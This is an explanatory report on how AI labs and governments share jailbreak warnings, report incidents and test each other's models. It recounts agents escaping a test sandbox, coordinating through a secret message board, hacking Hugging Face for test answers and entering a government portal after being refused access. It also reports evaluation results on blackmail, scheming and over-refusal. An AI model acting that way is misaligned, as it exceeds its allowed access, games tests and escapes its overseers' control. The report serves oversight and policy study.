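Suppose staff who test company A's model by attacking it find the translation jailbreak, which gets forbidden answers about pathogens in 80 of 100 attempts. Company B has never seen it. The jailbreak is invented, and so are the steps in this example, because the FMF hasn't published its procedure.

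1. **Monday.** A's staff write down the pattern of the prompt, the model they tried it on and the success rate. They leave out the answers, which are dangerous in themselves.
2. **Tuesday.** A reviewer at A confirms that the report belongs in the vulnerability category and removes anything about unreleased products. A then sends it through the shared channel.
3. **Wednesday.** B's safety team tries the pattern on its own model, and it works in 30 of 100 attempts. B can't copy A's repair, because its filters work differently.
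4. **Thursday.** B generates several hundred variations and trains its filter on them. It also checks that the filter still lets real translators do their work.
5. **Friday.** B installs the new filter and tells A about a variation that neither company had thought of. A tries it and finds that it gets past A's own repair.

B's reply on Friday is easy to neglect, but it gives A a selfish reason to send the next warning.

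A also has to decide whether to send the report before repairing its own model. Suppose A's repair takes four days and B's takes three, ignoring review time. If A sends the report at once, both models are repaired by the fourth day. If A repairs its own model first, B's remains exposed until the seventh. But sending the report at once gives a competitor's staff an attack that works on A's product for four days, so A will do it only if it trusts them not to leak or use the attack.

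### Choices that shape the channel

Anonymity makes it easier for developers to admit an embarrassing flaw. But the FMF has six members, so the style of a prompt or the behavior of a model may be enough to identify the sender. Anonymity also prevents recipients from asking the sender questions. It may be better for the FMF to know who sent each report, relay questions and answers, and keep the sender's name to itself.

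Raw records are more useful than summaries for tracing an attacker because a recipient can search for exact matches. They also contain customers' conversations and sometimes hazardous answers, so they take time to clean. How long a company can take depends on the type of information. Internet addresses should be shared almost immediately because an attacker can abandon them within hours. News of a dangerous capability stays relevant for months, so it can wait for a careful review.

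Sharing information only with companies that contribute would discourage free-riding, but it would also cut off companies with small security teams, whose models may be just as useful to an attacker. One compromise is to send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve richer material, such as test datasets, for contributors. The FMF has published nothing about a minimum contribution.

Too many reports can be as bad as too few. Meserole urged Congress to favor "signal rather than volume", and the Frontier Model Forum warns about information shared without context or ranking. A narrow scope helps with this but misses dangers that fit none of the three categories.

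Government access to these discussions is more contentious. The FMF argues that companies will hold back if taking part could expose them to penalties or trigger a duty to report to an authority. This is plausible, but it also suits the companies, because six competitors would know about a danger that no regulator had heard of. A partial solution is to bar regulators from demanding the messages companies send each other, while leaving the sender's legal duties unchanged, including any duty to report the underlying facts.

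US officials have also been building their own channels. In July 2026 the Trump administration unveiled Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse managed by the Treasury that was already receiving intelligence on vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) explained that it brings together AI developers and operators of essential services to address weaknesses that advanced AI finds in other people's software. This is separate from fixing flaws in the AI models themselves.

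The administration's AI Action Plan also called for a sharing center devoted to AI security, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The center was still in development in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), and officials did not want it to duplicate what companies already had. Meserole, who runs one of the existing channels, asked Congress to strengthen those channels rather than create new ones.

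### How sharing breaks down

The economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analyzed free-riding in security alliances in 2003. In a simplified version of their argument, two companies each want 12 units of protection, and each would have to spend 12 to get them alone. If each shares half of what it learns from its spending, each can spend 8 and get the other 4 units from its partner. If one company then stops sharing but keeps receiving the other's information, it still gets 12 units by spending 8, while the other drops to 8 units or has to spend more. Without some further incentive, both have a reason to stop sharing.

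In this example, even when sharing works, both companies are only as safe as before, and each spends a third less on security. Anyone who wants sharing to reduce danger therefore also has to monitor security spending.

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in 2005. In their model, customers buy more from companies they consider secure, so more sharing leads to more security spending, and vice versa. They also found that sharing is worth more when products are close substitutes, as the leading chatbots arguably are. Which model fits AI probably depends on the threat. A bank choosing an AI supplier will ask about stolen data and pay for good protection. It is much less likely to ask whether strangers can use the same AI model to learn about pathogens, so companies have a stronger incentive to free-ride on others' work on that problem.

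Counting the reports each company shares can identify one that shares nothing, but it rewards a company that submits fifty trivial jailbreaks and withholds a serious one. Recipients could instead record whether each report led them to change something. Late reporting is harder to punish because only the sender knows when it found the flaw. A company could withhold a warning until after a rival's launch and truthfully say that it had needed time to review the warning.

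Sharing vulnerability information could do more harm than withholding it if the information leaks. A shared collection of working jailbreaks is an obvious target for attackers, and each additional company increases the number of people with access. This is a reason to send the most dangerous material only to the few specialists who will fix the flaw, even though this is slower.

The FMF's rules address competitive use more directly than other failures, but rules about purpose are hard to enforce. A contract can't make B's managers forget what they learned about A's model from a capability warning. The permission to generate training data carries a similar risk, because hundreds of examples of cyberattacks can teach a model either to refuse such requests or to carry them out better, and A can't see which B trained its model to do. A would reveal less with a report that describes the test B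 should run but omits A's score.

Other industries have faced these problems for longer. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), each serving a sector such as finance, water or health care. Many still operate, so competitors can evidently sustain such an arrangement for decades. It is much harder to say how many attacks the centers have prevented, since a prevented attack leaves little trace.

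The US government's automated feed of threat data, which any company can join, provides clearer evidence. In 2020, an inspector general blamed the feed's poor quality partly on how few participants contributed. A second report, in 2024, found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. An open feed with no obligation to contribute is close to the worst case in the economists' models. A group of six companies whose staff know each other should do better.

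Legal fears also discourage companies from sharing information. A new federal threat-sharing forum lacks the liability protection of its predecessor. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the center's security chief, Errol Weiss, argues that companies relied on that protection to talk candidly about sensitive incidents.

### What aviation did about fear

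In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way of warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began to receive the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to a database that anyone can search. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. These protections don't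 cover accidents or crimes.

Several parts of this reporting system would suit AI. The body that receives reports has no power to punish and doesn't depend on the reporters for money. It accepts reports of near misses, and the limits of the immunity are clear in advance. Outsiders can read the results, unlike those from the FMF's channel. But voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many people didn't report.

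Anonymity is the feature of aviation incident reporting that transfers worst to frontier AI. A pilot who files a report is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands of others, but a report about a frontier model could have come from only a handful of companies. Reporting also protects a pilot's license, while a company that admits a flaw exposes itself to consequences from customers and investors, from which no regulator can grant it immunity.

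### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces some of these risks. It protects companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address an attack came from or the method it used, and "defensive measures" with the government or each other. Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, lists its main protections: an antitrust exemption, confidential treatment of business information given to the government, preservation of attorney-client privilege, and precedence over state law. The act also limits how regulators may use what companies share (Hunton, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*). In return, companies must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

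The Act covers the FMF's three categories unevenly. Threats, such as an attacker's accounts, fit best. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent hand over a customer's files probably fits too. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen may not, because the law is about attacks on information systems, and here the system is working and nobody has stolen anything. A capability of concern is even less likely to fit. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation. His request suggests that the FMF's lawyers don't consider the question settled.

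The law has also become unreliable. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that autumn until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed a retroactive extension to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law has since extended it to 11 December 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to protect free speech, as the main obstacle to a longer renewal. The trade associations it quotes warned in July that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections.

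The lapses may have mattered less than such warnings imply. The first appears to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. But companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the law soon, and they might behave differently if it lapsed permanently.

As of 1 December, Congress had not renewed the Act beyond 11 December. The House has passed a defense bill that would extend it through 2035, MeriTalk reports, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version in July and had not returned to it by early November. Another stopgap spending law looked more likely. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* called one apparently inevitable on 30 November, although the parties had not agreed on its terms. The White House had suggested that it run until 31 March. Every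 extension of the Act so far has been part of a funding law, so a new one would probably include it too. If the Act lapses, a company that passes on a warning on 12 December would have to rely on its contract with the recipient and hope that Congress again makes the renewal retroactive.

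## Warning governments and affected parties about incidents

A warning about a jailbreak can help before the flaw has hurt anyone, but when a company's model has already broken into someone else's systems, the company has to tell specific people quickly. OpenAI faced this situation twice in 2026, after the July attack on Hugging Face and after an intrusion into an Australian government website.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

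In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) distinguished information sharing, incident reporting and incident response by purpose, timing and direction. The examples here come from the Hugging Face incident, which happened two months later.

| Activity | Timing | Direction | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing | Several directions | Learning and prevention | OpenAI's talk about the attack at a security conference |
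| Incident reporting | Afterwards, within a set period | Usually from a company to an authority | Awareness and oversight | Hugging Face's report to law enforcement |
| Incident response | In real time | Depends on the case | Containment and repair | The two companies comparing evidence |

These purposes call for different messages. Regulators need an accurate account, while victims need a rough warning immediately, even if parts of it turn out to be wrong. The FMF argues that deadlines that assume the company has already found the root cause will produce unreliable reports. It includes affected parties among the participants in incident response but proposes no deadline for telling them. It also warns that requiring reports doesn't give the recipient the staff or skills to act on them.

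### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet from a restricted environment. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices unauthorized internet access and agents leaving each other messages | No recorded notice to outsiders |
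| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | No recorded notice to outsiders |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that someone had taken control of a shared software service | OpenAI tells JFrog, the software's maker, about the flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | |
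| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, looking for answers to the test | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent | Hugging Face tells the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test | |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
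| 21 July | OpenAI names its models as the attackers | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the incident on the day it realized it was responsible. Nearly all of the delay reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* came before that, because OpenAI had not understood what its own staff and tools had already seen. A legal deadline that starts when a company knows it is responsible would not have made the warning come sooner.

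The companies made the connection partly by luck. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. Each company therefore had part of the answer on 17 July, when they were in touch about something else. If they had shared what they knew then, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before 19 July, when agents broke further into its own infrastructure.

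The signs from May could have been more useful. On 26 May, agents used exposed login tokens to act through Hugging Face users' accounts. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and it may not have noticed at the time. If it had investigated and warned Hugging Face, the company would have had more than six weeks to look for similar activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some could have prompted an earlier response. It also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although this is easier to show in hindsight.

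JFrog received its warning roughly a day after OpenAI's responders began investigating the outage. The software industry has a long-established practice for reporting flaws to the company that can fix them, but OpenAI's staff had no comparable routine for telling outsiders that agents had escaped from a test.

OpenAI's first public account was also incomplete. A week later, OpenAI (2026) updated its July announcement to disclose that the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it would keep notifying the services' owners. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure for a fuller explanation, which took five weeks to arrive.

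On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published a 91-page analysis alongside OpenAI's 37-page report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the analysis focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board, and OpenAI asked the two organizations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the observations in May, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, and the contact with Hugging Face. The outside analysis can help explain why the agents attacked, but the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of who at the company knew what.

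### An email to a public inbox

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was collecting data on Australian public health spending. Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall* reports that the agent found a way into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, after repeatedly being denied access. It reached non-public files and wrote data to the server, but apparently took no personal information.

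Accounts of the incident's extent differ. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* mentions three government websites. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on government documents and the Guardian, refers to the health agency's data and three other systems.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who told whom |
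|---|---|---|
| June | The agent enters the portal | |
| August | OpenAI discovers the intrusion | No recorded notice to the government |
| Early September | Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, meets Sam Altman | No formal notice |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public government inbox | OpenAI tells the government |
| Later in September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the incident | The government tells the public |
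| 29 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | |
| 10 November | The government releases the recommendations of its review | |

The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing Australia's ABC, dates the notice to 10 September, while the Guardian puts it in mid-September. These accounts date the discovery only to August. If the 10 September date is right, OpenAI waited between 10 and 40 days after learning of the intrusion, a delay that a deadline would have helped shorten.

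A 72-hour deadline would not have been enough. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's reporting met none of these standards. A company can meet the deadline with an email that nobody reads for a week, so an authority has to publish an address for urgent notices and have someone on duty to read them.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have broken any law by choosing when to report. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that notifying was at their discretion, and both said they would welcome a duty to report. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

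The prime minister's department led a rapid review with the country's cybersecurity agencies and its AI Safety Institute. It made 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted, but the government did not publish the findings behind them. Three matter most here:

- Recommendation 3 asks the government to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting that covers misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents.
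- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses.
- Recommendation 8 asks departments to consider criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches, and an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

The wording only commits officials to consider the criminal offence, although some coverage treated it as settled. The government separately announced plans for six obligations on frontier AI companies, including rapid notification of incidents, and for a regulator to enforce them. It expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. As Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out, the government hasn't yet said what counts as an incident or how quickly companies must report one.

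### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Australia could draw on three approaches to incident reporting: California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but it sets out how a company can meet its legal duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents without undue delay.

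| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from loss of control or tampering with or theft of a model; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Largely California's list, after amendments | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches; serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
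| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from learning of the incident or having good reason to believe it occurred | First report within 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for other harm; later updates and a final report |
| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services; a public safety authority if danger is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
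| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 | Broadly as in California | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

The two American laws might not have covered either incident. Nobody died or was injured, and California's threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The clause on deception comes closest to the Hugging Face attack, since the agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader, covering a model that acted without a user's request if this showed an increased risk of critical harm.

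The EU code fits better because it names serious cybersecurity breaches. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal research model that carried out most of the attack. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part, so OpenAI might have had to report the damage Sol did but not the larger share done by the internal model.

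None of the three sets a deadline for telling the victim. Other laws may, especially when a breach exposes personal data, but a company could comply with California's or the EU's rules while Hugging Face was still looking for its attacker. A separate duty would fill this gap by requiring a company to warn others as soon as it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a model has entered their systems. It is better to require a warning at that point than to wait for certainty, because the victim may have the missing evidence, as Hugging Face did.

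### Warnings before any harm

Under an early-warning scheme, developers tell a government what a model can do before anyone misuses it. In 2024, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed one in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. A developer or outside tester who finds a dangerous capability would report it to a single government coordinator. The coordinator would assess the report and pass it to the agencies responsible for that danger, which could then prepare defences. For example, if tests showed that a model could find flaws in water utilities' software, the utilities might get time to fix them before the model was released.

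SB 53 has a modest reporting requirement. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This gives the office information about unreleased models, but a quarterly summary is slow given that agents at OpenAI went from a first known escape to breaking into another company in under seven weeks.

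False alarms would probably be common. Suppose developers assess 100 new capabilities in a year, of which two are truly dangerous. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others will produce about 12 warnings, and fewer than two will be right. A warning should therefore lead first to a step that causes little disruption, such as a second test by a government institute. If every warning delayed a product, developers would have good reason to set their warning thresholds high, and governments would soon stop believing the warnings they did receive.

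Early warnings also need tighter secrecy than incident reports, because describing what a model can do may help someone steal or imitate it. But too much secrecy can keep a warning from those it is meant to protect, such as water utilities.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A foreign government can't learn from a domestic scheme whether an attack on its systems was deliberate. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced an AI-incident channel with China and a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement, which the Express Tribune covered, used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead.

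The Hugging Face attack shows why the channel would be useful. If the agents had broken into a Chinese state company, investigators there would have found an American server in their evidence and no human attacker to question. The American government could have called promptly to explain the accident, if it had known about it. OpenAI itself didn't make the connection until a week after the attack ended, so the channel depends on companies first telling their own governments.

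Countries set a precedent after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, when they agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Other countries can detect radiation even if the government responsible stays silent, as Swedish monitors did after Chernobyl, but an AI company's failed test may produce nothing that other countries can detect. Communication lines also fail when one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The new channel would be more useful with agreed triggers, named officials on both sides and regular practice calls.

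### Penalties and the incentive not to look

Penalties for failing to report can backfire because a company that polices itself also produces the evidence that others use against it. Jennifer Arlen, a legal scholar, described this problem in 1994.

A fine for hiding known incidents can leave a company better off not looking for them. Suppose an incident has happened that the company hasn't noticed but would find if it investigated. Reporting it would cost the company 10 in lawsuits and lost customers. Hiding it would bring a fine of 100 if outsiders discovered it, and with a 30% chance of discovery the expected cost is 30, so a company that knows will report. If the company never investigates, it has nothing to report and pays only 20 in ordinary damages if outsiders find out. Its expected cost is then 6, which is less than the 10 it would lose by investigating and reporting. Raising the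 fine for hiding from 100 to 1,000 wouldn't change either of those costs.

Two changes help. The law can penalize careless monitoring, so that being caught in ignorance costs 40 instead of 20 and the expected cost of not looking rises to 12. Alternatively, it can protect companies that report, so that reporting costs 5. Australia's possible "failure to prevent" offence would penalize careless monitoring if courts treated adequate monitoring as one of the reasonable steps a company must take.

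Real companies also investigate for reasons that this example leaves out, such as repairing their own systems. OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion while reviewing its models' wider activity after the Hugging Face attack, and may well have found it through that review. If so, the review led to a parliamentary inquiry, a public apology and proposals for a new criminal offence. Other companies will have noticed this, but also that Australia was angry largely because OpenAI's notice came late and went to the wrong place, which OpenAI could have avoided.

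### Protecting near-miss reports

The usual answer is to protect companies that report near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Aviation has protected pilots this way for fifty years. Australia already has "limited use" rules for some cyber reports, which restrict how the authorities can use the information a company volunteers against it. Both the rapid review and a parliamentary committee support something similar for AI. Piper Alderman observes that the government's announcement of its new obligations didn't mention such protection.

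There is some evidence that such protection can work for companies as well as individuals. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that American companies that voluntarily disclosed environmental violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance. But those companies had chosen to come forward, so the result is weaker evidence about companies that would prefer to keep quiet.

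The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels, because a broad legal duty could swamp an authority with trivial reports. The weakness of this approach is that staff won't report a near miss they don't recognize. In June, on-call staff at OpenAI investigated an alert and decided the test could continue. A short list of events that must be reported would depend less on staff judgment. OpenAI is now drafting internal triggers that could supply such a list, including attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents and evasion of another company's security controls.

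Protecting those who report incidents has drawbacks. A regulator may learn of serious negligence and be unable to use the report to punish it. A company could also report a problem mainly to gain protection before a journalist or a victim exposes it. If reports stay confidential, customers and other developers may learn nothing. Someone also has to decide what counts as a near miss. Albanese called the Medicare incident "minor" for personal privacy, but an agent had entered a government system without permission.

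A reasonable compromise is to protect the report but not the underlying facts, so that regulators can still act on evidence they gather independently. The company would lose this protection if it missed the deadline, did not fix the problem or did not warn a party whose systems its model had entered. Under these terms, OpenAI would have earned some protection for a report to the Australian government within days of the discovery in August, but not for the email of 10 September.

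## Letting rivals, governments and researchers test a model

A near-miss report describes something a model has already done. Outside testers can sometimes find the underlying weakness earlier if the developer gives them access to the model. Rivals, governments and academic researchers get access on very different terms, which limit what they can find.

### Two rivals test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day.

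Both companies ran their tests through the public developer API, the paid interface for programmers. Developers normally use separate filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and each company relaxed some of these for the other. Suppose a model complies with 60 out of 100 dangerous requests and the filters stop 57 of those answers. A customer would see three of them, while a tester with the filters off would see all 60, as would an attacker who got past the filters. The results therefore describe the models themselves and may not match what customers of ChatGPT or the Claude app saw.

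| | Anthropic tests OpenAI | OpenAI tests Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, blackmail, hidden sabotage | Obedience to original instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming |
| Grading | Mostly by Claude, with staff reading samples | Mostly automated, with staff reading samples |
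| Main handicap | A set-up for using tools that suits Claude | Many tests that grew out of attacks on OpenAI's own models |

Most of Anthropic's work relied on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that played the user and invented situations for the other model. From 250 short instructions, it produced about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, normally without being told which model it was judging.

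GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When background instructions encouraged compliance, they helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks and make illegal drugs, usually after a single direct request. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but took more persuading. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's best models, though it wrongly refused requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate set of fictional scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Bowman and colleagues had altered the scenarios for these two models, so their figures aren't comparable with the other models'. They concluded that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned.

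A second automated auditor, which ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, produced less favorable results for o3. On this measure, o3 was no better than the Claude models, so someone who saw only one auditor's results would judge o3 differently depending on which auditor it was.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at sticking to their original instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on a test of keeping a password secret. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. This reduced their errors, but in a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers.

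OpenAI's jailbreak test asked each model 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in roughly 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but staff who read the transcripts attributed most of the gap to the automated grader, which often counted a tactful redirection as compliance. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated scenarios 100 times each to look for scheming, such as breaking a promise to a supervisor or lying about finished work. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models. These tests can still miss rare behaviour, since a model that schemes in one run out of 100 on average has a 37% chance of not scheming in any of 100 runs.

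Each company had fitted its tests to its own models, which distorted the results. Anthropic sent instructions about tools as plain text, a format it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. The format probably made OpenAI's models look clumsier than they were. OpenAI's testers had found many of their trick conversations by attacking OpenAI's models. Replaying these on Claude probably made Claude look more robust than it would have been against attacks designed for it.

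Both papers warn against precise comparisons for reasons like these. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and it had to leave out OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, o3-pro, which didn't work with Anthropic's tools.

The exercise is an encouraging sign that rivals can report candidly on each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publishing, to catch misunderstandings, and both still published findings that favoured the other. But each company chose which of its own tests to run, and neither submitted a product it was about to launch. By the time the papers came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1.

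The companies also don't seem to have learned much from the tests. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its own research priorities, and it valued the unusual scenarios mainly as extra confirmation. It described the tests as "overall straightforward to run", while Bowman and colleagues complained of "substantial logistical investment".

Neither paper sets a date for a second round. Bowman and colleagues expect such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, and suggest that publishing test materials would reach more developers. But developers can train their models to pass published tests, deliberately or by accident.

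### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's ordinary access

At the end of July 2025, after the testing but before the papers were published, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude's API. An Anthropic spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5, and that this violated the terms of service. The terms bar customers from using the service to "build a competing product", according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

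The companies described the use differently. OpenAI said the access allowed for standard benchmarking and safety improvements, according to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025). The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

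The joint papers appeared less than a month later, so the dispute evidently didn't end the cooperation. But the tests were already over, and it is less clear whether they would have been completed after a cut-off halfway through.

The companies could disagree in good faith about whether a test is safety research or competitive research, because the same comparison serves both purposes. If OpenAI finds that Claude refuses more dangerous requests than its own model does, it has learned about both safety and a competitor's product. Under ordinary terms of service, the company that owns the model decides which purpose counts. An agreement on cross-lab evaluation should therefore give the tester a separate account, name the permitted tests and require notice before either company closes the account. A separate account would also make it easier to distinguish thousands of test prompts from an attempt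 to copy the model by distillation.

### Governments as testers

Governments were testing unreleased models before these two companies tested each other's public ones. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a joint test by what were then called the US and UK AI Safety Institutes. OpenAI gave the institutes access to o1 for a limited period, and they reported their findings to the company before it released the model on 5 December 2024. The public got a summary on 18 December.

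| Tests of o1 | Result for o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 45% solved | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level cybersecurity challenges, from a partly private set of 47 | 36% solved | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 48% of the best human improvement | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 50% solved | 67% |

On cybersecurity, o1 did better than the comparison models on the American institute's tasks but worse on the British institute's. Some of this may be chance, since NIST warns that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error. Still, a government relying on only one institute would have got a different impression of o1's hacking skills depending on which one it was.

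The version the institutes tested also had trouble using tools. They adapted their software to compensate and cautioned that a better-tuned version might score higher. They published no British findings on biology.

The American institute is now called CAISI, and its access to models still rests on voluntary agreements. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can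 take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a broader voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

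The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was final. According to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. Until the White House publishes the text, outsiders cannot judge a company's claim to have followed the framework.

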